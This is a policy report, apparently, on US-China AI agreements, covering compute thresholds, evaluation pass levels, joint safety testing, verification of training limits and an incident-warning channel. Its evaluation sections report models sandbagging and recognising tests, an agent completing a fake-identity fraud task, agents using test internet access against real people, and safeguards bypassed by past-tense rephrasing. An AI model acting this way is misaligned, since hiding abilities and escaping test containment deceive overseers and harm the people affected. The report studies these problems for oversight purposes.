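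The third problem is copying. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the smaller model acquires much of the stronger one's ability with far less computing. A developer can also train an existing model further, typically with less than 1 per cent of the original computing. An agreement could treat any model derived from a covered model as covered too. That would work for openly published models whose origin is known, but a developer that secretly copied a foreign rival's chatbot would be very unlikely to declare it.

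Ansari still recommends thresholds as a first filter, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a threshold spares smaller developers the burden of regulation. The paper describes the 10^26 line as meant to rise so that it still covers only a few frontier models. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to follow the frontier, but if the aim is to catch a fixed dangerous ability, training methods that need less compute are a reason to lower it. Drafters should decide which aim they have and add a short screening test for models just below the line. The EU already has a partial remedy, because the European Commission can designate a model below the EU's own threshold if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it.

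### Choosing a test and a pass level

To test whether a model is "good at hacking", assessors need a definition that specifies what the model must achieve, who is using it, and what tools and help they have. Assessors then mostly choose between benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, so two countries can run the same one and compare results. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses and can change their approach as they learn. The results depend heavily on who is on the team, how long they have and what access they get.

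*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in real use. Models can get benchmark questions right by using shortcuts, and a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top. In one study, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Other researchers got past safeguards just by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues also caution that a red team's failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low.

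Britain's AI Security Institute says evaluators have no settled way to test whole AI systems, meaning a model together with its software and tools. This is a serious gap for a standard on hacking, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once it can run programs.

Even a good test needs a carefully chosen pass level. If a model attacks a practice network ten times and fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Assessors would need about 300 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, which is why the standard at the start of this section uses that number. Real attackers can also try repeatedly. A model that succeeds in one attempt in five has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The standard therefore has to specify the number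 of attempts and whether one successful attack means the model fails the test.

### What the institutes' joint tests found

Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of public testing bodies, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, but not China, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In their first joint test, members ran one model on two software platforms and compared their methods, the network reported.

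*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested AI agents, models that can use tools to carry out tasks. Institutes from eight countries and the European Commission took part. The first half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but included a hidden malicious instruction, or required the agent to notice a risk and ask for clarification.

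The larger of the two models passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the smaller about 23 per cent. These results are poor, but an agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly, as well as by doing harm. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed in execution. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent also has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so assessors could not tell with confidence whether the larger model met a pass level of 50 per cent.

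Two other AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people graded it separately. One AI judge disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For instance, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. But in Mandarin both were stricter than the people. American and Chinese assessors who used the same AI judge in their own languages could therefore give the same behaviour different grades. An agreement should require people to check a sample of the grades in every language.

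In the second half, the institutes gave two other models hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, one much harder than the other. They varied the instructions, the tools, the amount of computing and a setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Most of the other changes made little difference, though more randomness hurt one model. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts but not in others. Neither model gained much from extra computing, but stronger models may use it better. If a clause required "a test for hacking" without naming the tasks, whoever picked them would largely determine the result.

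The network, now called NAAIMES, published its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. The guidance covers automated tests of language models and is meant for outside evaluators (Australian Department of Industry, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). It builds on an American document, according to NAAIMES (2026), which should make it easier for the US government to accept. But the guidance does not set any pass levels.

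### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. They also report that some models have performed below their ability in experiments, which researchers call sandbagging. Agents in the joint exercise sometimes noticed that their surroundings were simulated. One completed a task to create a fake identity and apply for a US social security number, while advising the user to treat "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

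That agent may have looked more dangerous than it was, because it might have refused a request it took to be real. A model that sandbags, or deliberately holds back, looks less dangerous than it is. This is worse for a safety standard, because even 300 failed attacks would not show that the model is safe. Assessors can make sandbagging harder by first training a copy of the model on similar tasks, which tends to bring out abilities it already has. To do that, they need much deeper access than an ordinary customer gets.

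Assessors can also make the test more realistic, but this creates other dangers. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access during a hacking test because real attackers would have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its work around the start of October. A standard for testing dangerous abilities therefore needs containment rules for assessors as well as developers.

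### The rules in force

The EU's rules are the most complete. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in 2025, explains how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not Meta or any leading Chinese developer. The code leaves developers to define and justify the level of risk they accept, so two companies could both comply while accepting different levels of risk.

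Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By 31 December they are to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

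Most of these commitments concern how a company is organised. The most testable one is that controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An assessor could count such incidents. But the companies set their own minimum standards, and the Accord is voluntary, though the White House has considered making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

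The federal government also reviews models before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that provides for a 30-day review, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, PPC Land reported. In August his administration finalized a set of voluntary hacking tests, but an official did not say what they would measure or how the government would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The government kept the testing framework private, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules", Fortune (2026) reported. It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to answer them. There is less reason to hide the pass level, and a developer that does not know it cannot easily contest a decision, a problem Tech Policy Press raises.

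American tests can still have severe consequences. In June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively off the market until the company strengthened their security. A foreign government could not tell from this which test result would lead Washington to do it again.

China's technical standard for public generative AI services, first issued in 2024, sets exact pass levels. At least 90 per cent of a sample of a model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. Much of the standard's testing concerns political and other banned content. For frontier risks, China relies on guidance instead. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in 2025, classifies risks, including loss of control, and recommends countermeasures. Seventeen Chinese companies made voluntary safety pledges in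 December 2024. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a frontier risk framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that models should not cross. This framework resembles those of Western companies and has no legal force.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law with a voluntary code | Voluntary Accord and federal tests; binding law in California | Binding rules for public services; guidance on frontier risks |
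| Coverage | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Six signatories of the Accord; 10^26 operations in California | Public services, with no computing line |
| Main subjects | Hacking, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Hacking; unexpected access to outside systems | Content; the guidance adds frontier risks |
| Pass level | Developers set and justify it | Unpublished for federal tests; companies' own under the Accord | Exact for content, not for frontier risks |
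| Consequence of failure | Fines and limits on sale | None in the Accord; export controls in one case | Regulators can keep a service from launching |

### What governments could already recognise

China's Action Plan proposes mutual recognition of safety assessments, and the EU and California are closest to achieving it. Both require developers to document how they manage serious risks and to report serious incidents, so a developer could submit much the same paperwork to both. Many developers already produce such paperwork. At least 20 have published reports under the G7's voluntary scheme, and Bengio and colleagues compare the safety frameworks of twelve companies.

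The United States and China overlap mainly in what they consider dangerous. Hacking and biological or chemical weapons appear in nearly all twelve company frameworks and in the Shanghai framework, and the American federal tests are about hacking. The two governments could therefore accept each other's records of tests on these subjects if the records stated the kinds of task, the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget. Washington would have to disclose what its tests measure, at least confidentially. The governments should not yet accept each other's verdict that a model is safe, because their pass levels are either private or nonexistent. Audits are not ready for mutual recognition, because the outside auditors of frontier developers have no common standard.

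The two countries also lack a shared technical body to settle the details. Of the two, only the United States belongs to the institutes' network, and only China is listed among the countries that nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. Chinese laboratories could follow the network's published guidance without joining. If both countries tested the same openly published model, they would learn how far their methods differ without exposing any company's secrets.

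### How a standard fails

Developers can get around a standard by choosing their own tests. An outsider might notice that the tests change from one model to the next, that some results are missing, or that nobody else can repeat them. At the end of 2025, Elon Musk's xAI based its risk thresholds on public benchmarks. Anyone can check those, but a developer can also train a model to do well on them. Outside testing is weak protection if companies can decline it. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not give Britain's institute access to new models, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month. Assessors should take test tasks from a private collection and have a legal right to run them.

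A change in the pass level is harder to notice. Some companies judge a model by how much danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. That baseline rises as rivals release more dangerous models, so a model that would have failed last year can pass under the same policy. Developers also sometimes have good reasons to revise a level. The way to tell justified changes from unjustified ones is to have the developer deposit its pass level with the assessors before testing and apply any later change only to future models.

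The most obvious failure is that a bad result changes nothing. Signs of this are that a model fails and is still released on the planned date, or that years pass without any model failing. Under Meta's framework at the end of 2025, the company would not release a model it rated a high risk and would stop developing one it rated critical. But Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check developers' decisions about acceptable risk before release. The Accord has a similar gap, because it sets no deadline for the auditors and companies could keep selling a model after a bad audit.

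In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and they added safeguards without waiting for proof. An international standard could require safeguards in such cases, so that a developer gains nothing from an inconclusive test.

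## Checking that other countries keep to the rules

A government that holds back a model or limits its companies' training will want evidence that its rivals are doing the same. The best-known verification system is the IAEA's for nuclear material, and much of it could be adapted to find large groups of AI chips. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder, and the IAEA has never had to solve that problem.

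### How the IAEA checks

A country declares its nuclear sites and lists the material at each one by type, amount, form and location. The agency compares the list with earlier ones and with records of deliveries and shipments. Inspectors then visit to count and measure the material. If some is missing, the country has to explain where it went.

The IAEA plans these visits around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, so inspectors have to check the metal more often. The IAEA set these amounts partly because of its budget. Moore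 (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same.

Inspectors can't find a secret site by checking a country's accounts of its declared material. After inspectors found Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, the IAEA began checking that declarations were complete as well as accurate. It does not do this for the United States or China. As recognised nuclear powers, they let the agency check only selected facilities and can withdraw material from its supervision, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI agreement that checked declarations for both accuracy and completeness would require both countries to accept checks that neither accepts from the IAEA.

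| IAEA practice | AI counterpart | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Countries declare nuclear sites | Countries declare large data centres | Most data centres have ordinary commercial uses |
| Sites list their nuclear material | Operators list chips, servers and networking equipment | The list does not show what the chips computed |
| Inspectors measure material and compare it with the accounts | Inspectors count chips and compare the computing done with the declared work | A finished computation leaves no material to sample |
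| 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 triggers concern | A set number of chips triggers concern | The dangerous number falls as algorithms improve |
| Visits depend on how fast material could become a bomb | Checks depend on how fast chips could train a prohibited model | A large data centre could do it between visits |

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools. She rated equipment lists as hard to introduce soon because no international body has the power to demand them. The agency also keeps a database of news, company announcements and scientific papers, which analysts use to check what countries declare. This tool is easier to copy because researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission.

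The most detailed attempt to set an AI "significant quantity" comes from MIRI, whose researchers want to stop companies and governments from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to a well-funded university lab's equipment.

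By the draft's figures, 100 H100s would need about four months to reach the 10^24 limit, and 1,000 would need 12 days. A data centre with 100,000 could do it in under three hours. Inspectors could not visit often enough to catch that, so the largest sites would need sensors that run all the time.

### Finding the chips and the buildings

An international chip registry, which does not exist yet, would record every advanced AI chip from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the records. The factory is a practical place to start because few companies make the essential parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only three firms produce the fast memory these chips need.

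Public research suggests how many chips a registry could trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips. Governments with access to sales records could trace more, but they would still miss smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

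A registry would expose how many chips each company bought and where it keeps them. An enemy could use the locations as a target list. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's cooperation. Analysts look for cooling equipment, electrical substations and waste heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this works reliably for data centres down to about 10 megawatts, the power used by roughly 10,000 H100s. Satellite images expose few secrets and are already available, but a smaller data centre can look like any other building, and a large one could be underground or disguised as a factory. Under MIRI's plan, inspectors would visit other heavy users of electricity,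 such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had filled them with chips.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

A power meter on a data centre's supply cable could show whether the chips inside are training a model. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The power use of chips answering users' questions has no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

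They then tried eight ways to disguise the training. Only one worked, varying the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree. It hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale trials, training an equally good model with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much computing.

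These are good results for a cheap meter that reveals almost nothing about the model. But Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power readings instead of measuring them in a real data centre, and other computing work with a similar pattern of power use also set off the detector. The meter can show that training is probably under way, but not which model the developer is training or whether it is dangerous.

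Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, look for hidden rooms and check that nobody has tampered with the meters. But the Baruch Plan's history shows how strongly a government can resist letting foreign officials in, and an AI company has secrets that a visitor could steal in seconds. Nuclear inspectors have long worked with escorts from the host country, which reduces this risk. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment so that they can admit inspectors later. Even when the host cooperates, inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a prohibited model or translating emails.

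Chips could also produce records of how they are used. Some already have security features that restrict them to approved basic software and sign a hard-to-forge record of their work. In principle, such a record could prove which data and code produced a model. A stricter version would make the chip stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of these features in a pilot with Anthropic to test AI confidentially.

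The weakness is that one side has to trust chips the other may have designed or altered. Baker and colleagues doubt that current security features would withstand a determined government. They cite a graduate student who broke into one of Intel's security chips with a laptop in 2020. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have sold, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. A rival that controlled the licences could also shut down a country's data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

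Separate devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap, for example, copies a sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with what the declared work should produce. The two countries could design the tap together and make it in an older, simpler factory that both can inspect. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work to build and install. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the most thorough taps would require companies to redesign equipment right next to the chip, and a full system might need millions of devices. Their estimate is probably safer for a drafter to use, since nobody has yet built such a system for a whole data centre.

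### Re-running samples of the training

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model on certain data with 10^25 operations. It could lie about the data, or use part of the computing for something else. To let inspectors check, the developer would save copies of the unfinished model at regular points during training. Inspectors would pick some of these copies at random, repeat the declared training from each one, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy.

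They would not have to repeat much of it. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, and each check reliably exposed a false one, 60 random checks would find at least one with a probability of about 95 per cent:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

In practice each check is less reliable. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs, so inspectors must allow some error, and a developer could try to forge saved copies that fall within it. Researchers have built early versions of this method and found ways to fool them. Re-running also can't detect training that the developer never declared. To find it, inspectors need meters that estimate how much computing the whole site did, so they can look for undeclared work.

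This method needs access to the model, the data and the code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard together. During training, the developer would publish a short code, or fingerprint, calculated from its files. It would later bring the files to the neutral site, where computers would confirm that the files match the fingerprint, run the checks and release only the result, so the inspectors would never see the files. The mathematics behind these fingerprints is well established, but no neutral data centre exists, and each government would have to be confident that the other had not bugged it.

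### People who know

Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and any of them might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. An agreement could let employees see what their company has declared, give them regular private meetings with inspectors and reward accurate reports. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would ask only whether the declarations were true.

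A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, so governments could start one sooner than any system that monitors chips. It can also reveal things sensors would miss, such as a plan to tamper with them. But a government can choose a small, loyal team for a secret project and watch its members closely, and developers may need fewer people as AI does more of the work. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on personnel alone. That seems right, especially because foreign inspectors cannot guarantee that an employee who reports on a secret state project will be protected from the state.

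Intelligence agencies will look for violations whether or not an agreement mentions intelligence gathering. The IAEA has often learned of cheating from national intelligence agencies. MIRI's draft would openly commit the United States and China to using their own intelligence alongside the shared inspections.

### Why a very large training run is hard to hide

A hypothetical developer wants to train a model with 10^27 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each of its chips can do 10^15 operations a second, but achieves only 40 per cent of that because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips.

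Work per chip = 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 operations

Chips needed = 10^27 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 290,000

Power = 290,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 400 megawatts

The 1.4 kilowatts includes each chip's share of the servers, networking and cooling. An H100 alone draws half as much.

At 2025 prices, 290,000 H100s would cost about $9 billion. A data centre housing them would use 40 times as much power as the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect, and would need its own substation and large transmission lines. A country could bury the lines, but Scher and colleagues note that the digging would take a long time and be visible from space. Suppliers, builders and electricity companies would also know about the site.

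The purpose of the site is much easier to hide. A company could declare the data centre, say that it runs a chatbot there, and train a prohibited model instead. Satellite images would not reveal this. Only meters, inspectors, re-runs or an employee could.

Smaller runs soon disappear from view. The same calculation gives these figures for 100 days of training:

| Training operations | Chips | Power |
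|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 10^26 (California's threshold) | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 (the EU's threshold) | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 (MIRI's proposed limit) | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

Satellites could probably find a site used for a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but not one at the EU's lower threshold. A developer willing to wait could make even the larger run harder to detect by spreading it over 400 days, which would take only 10 megawatts. MIRI's limit is far too low to check from outside, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, informers and inspections. MIRI's researchers accept this, and allow two years to register the smallest groups of chips.

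A developer could instead divide the 10^27 run among 41 sites, each just under 10 megawatts. The chips would lose time exchanging data over long distances, though Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that engineers will largely overcome this. The developer would still need 290,000 chips and many more staff to look after the buildings. A chip registry and whistleblowers are therefore better protection against a distributed run than satellites are.

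A thief who copies a model does not have to train one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Running it requires relatively few chips, too few for meters to detect. Developers might eventually encrypt models so that they work only on monitored chips, but this depends on chip security, which Baker and colleagues think is inadequate today.

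Better algorithms will also shrink the sites that inspectors have to find. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would need only a 5-megawatt site in four years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden data centres will fail before the other parts of verification do. They also compared eight treaty proposals and found more attention to monitoring known sites than to finding hidden ones.

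MIRI proposes restricting research on better algorithms as well. This would keep the limit useful for longer, but governments would have to monitor the work of thousands or tens of thousands of scientists, and a new algorithm is even easier to hide than a copied model. Baker and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to spread eventually anyway. They would use verification to monitor the newest models so that governments can prepare defences before others catch up. This aim is more modest, and the available methods come closer to achieving it.

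### Different duties need different evidence

A promise to test a model is much easier to check than a limit on training, because the developer can show that it did the test. To verify a limit, inspectors have to establish that nobody in the country has exceeded it, which means searching for hidden sites as well as checking known ones.

To show that it had met a duty to test a model, a developer could publish a fingerprint of the model and take the model to a neutral site, where assessors would run the tests. After release, the assessors could check that the model customers use gives the same answers as the one they tested. This wouldn't require satellites or a registry of every chip, but it also wouldn't reveal a second, untested model that the developer used only in its own offices. Checking compliance with a duty to test models before internal use would therefore require some of the same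 evidence as checking compliance with a training limit.

| Duty | What inspectors need to establish | Most useful evidence | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of training runs | No larger run took place anywhere | Chip registry, satellites, meters, re-runs | Small or distributed runs |
| Test a model before release | The tested model is the released one, and the results are real | Fingerprints and tests at a neutral site | Models kept for internal use |
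| Be able to halt a model | The off-switch works on every copy the developer runs | A drill in front of inspectors | Stolen or published copies |
| Report serious incidents | Nobody concealed one | Whistleblowers, intelligence, reports from victims | Incidents known to very few people |
| Protect models from theft | The defences can stop a skilled attacker | Security audits and trial break-ins | A theft that nobody has noticed |

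A single audit can check several of these duties at once. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that AI security institutes audit the models, security and management of any developer above a compute threshold, and that they have the power to pause the developer's work. Under a US-China agreement, each country would also have to decide whether to believe the findings of the other's institute.

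When an agreement does need several kinds of evidence, it is only as strong as the weakest of them. Baker and colleagues argue that a country intending to cheat will look for the check it is most likely to evade. If inspectors can account for every operation in declared data centres but can't find undeclared ones, the country will build an undeclared one. Money for verification should therefore go first to the biggest gap, which for a training limit is detecting undeclared data centres.

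### Should an agreement wait for verification?

Harack and colleagues make a strong case that an agreement nobody can check will do little. A government that can't detect cheating has to assume that its rival may be cheating, and will be reluctant to hold back its own companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced their report, adds that countries may refuse to regulate their companies unless they can see that rivals are regulating theirs. In the 1980s, better verification methods helped make possible the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. By contrast, the agreement banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it with a secret weapons programme.

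The Oxford researchers also thought countries could already check agreements to pool resources and, within political limits, to share knowledge of AI risks. In their view, countries could not verify rules about what data centres compute in 2025, so a government that signs a training limit today has to trust the others to keep to it. They thought such rules could become verifiable after five years of serious effort.

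The opposing argument is that waiting makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues expect more chips to spread around the world and warn that governments may start building secret data centres once they understand what is at stake. The amount of computing needed for a dangerous model is also falling, so a perfect verification system that is ready in 2031 might be designed to find sites that developers no longer need. MIRI's draft therefore begins with declarations, advance notice of large training runs and joint research on verification, and adds limits later.

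Governments may not need to wait for better verification technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often take its place. Inspectors who live at a data centre and can walk in at any time rely less on chips with built-in monitoring. This works only if governments are willing to let them in, so the main obstacle becomes political rather than technical.

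Nuclear history gives some support to starting early. The IAEA did not adopt numerical goals for detecting cheating until 1977, seven years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and these were only provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Its stricter inspection rules came twenty years later. Members improved the system while using it, although Iraq exploited the gaps in the meantime.

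The two sides disagree less if each rule is considered separately. How much checking a rule needs depends largely on what an honest country loses when the other cheats. If the United States tests its models for help with biological weapons and China secretly does not, Americans are still safer from American models, and the tests cost little compared with training. The same is true of an off-switch. But if the United States stops training larger models and China secretly continues, the United States may fall behind in a technology that both consider decisive. Governments can sensibly agree to tests and off-switches now and improve the checks later. They are unlikely to accept a strict training limit, or to keep to one for long, until they can check that the other side is complying.

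The negotiators of the Partial Test Ban Treaty left out the tests they could not verify. An AI agreement could likewise begin with testing and off-switches, and commit both countries to joint trials of power meters and re-running at a few real data centres. The countries could agree in advance on the detection and false alarm rates that the methods must achieve before talks on a training limit begin. A government that still said verification was not ready would then have to explain which result had fallen short.

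## Setting up warnings between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, an official line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. It is the most practical step they have taken together on AI, and unlike a training limit, it does not require inspectors or power meters. But neither government has published what counts as an incident, who sends a warning, or how the other side should respond.

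### The first talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive and said American officials had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. In its account, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. Neither government announced a date for a second round.

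Six months later, on 16 November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the American record, quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese summary contained the same commitment, which makes it firmer than anything either government has since attributed to the other on military AI. But the commitment is narrow, because either country could still let AI interpret radar warnings or recommend a nuclear strike, as long as a person made the decision. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of putting more AI into nuclear and related systems.

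Trump and Xi revived the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said afterwards that the leaders had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

### What each government published in September

On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Lonergan writes that the Americans proposed a dialogue at the meeting through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. The Chinese report of the day, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade, and its one sentence on AI gives no details.

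Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of eight results from the visit, the seventh of which is about AI. The White House published the American version in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. The table also uses the separate Chinese account of the leaders' conversation, which Lonergan quotes.

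| Subject | Chinese texts | American fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two sides "agree on the establishment" | The two countries "established" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | The same, for SI |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
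| Incident channel | Agreed, for "AI incidents" | Agreed, for "SI incidents" |
| Choice of term | "AI" throughout | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" |
| Human control | AI "must be kept under human control" | Not in the passage on AI |
| Misuse | The countries can "jointly prevent" it | Not in the passage on AI |

The two governments agree on a dialogue and a channel, which are the essentials. "Super intelligence" also has a much narrower meaning, so the rules for the channel should avoid both names and describe the events that require a warning.

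The missing line on human control reflects a difference in what the leaders wanted. Xi urged safeguards at the summit and Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He could accept a warning channel because it does not restrict what American companies build.

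China also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but an AI agent that broke into a military network would fall under both. Unless the governments decide in advance which line to use, officials could lose time in an emergency deciding whom to call.

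### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account reports no remark about AI by Trump and does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. The agreements the two leaders announced with Vladimir Putin the same day concerned energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

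The stronger commitment comes from an interview that Bessent gave to CNBC the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He worded it three ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no major operation should begin "without a human being involved". These are different rules, since a general who approved a bombing campaign and then let AI choose every target would satisfy the last version but break the first. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

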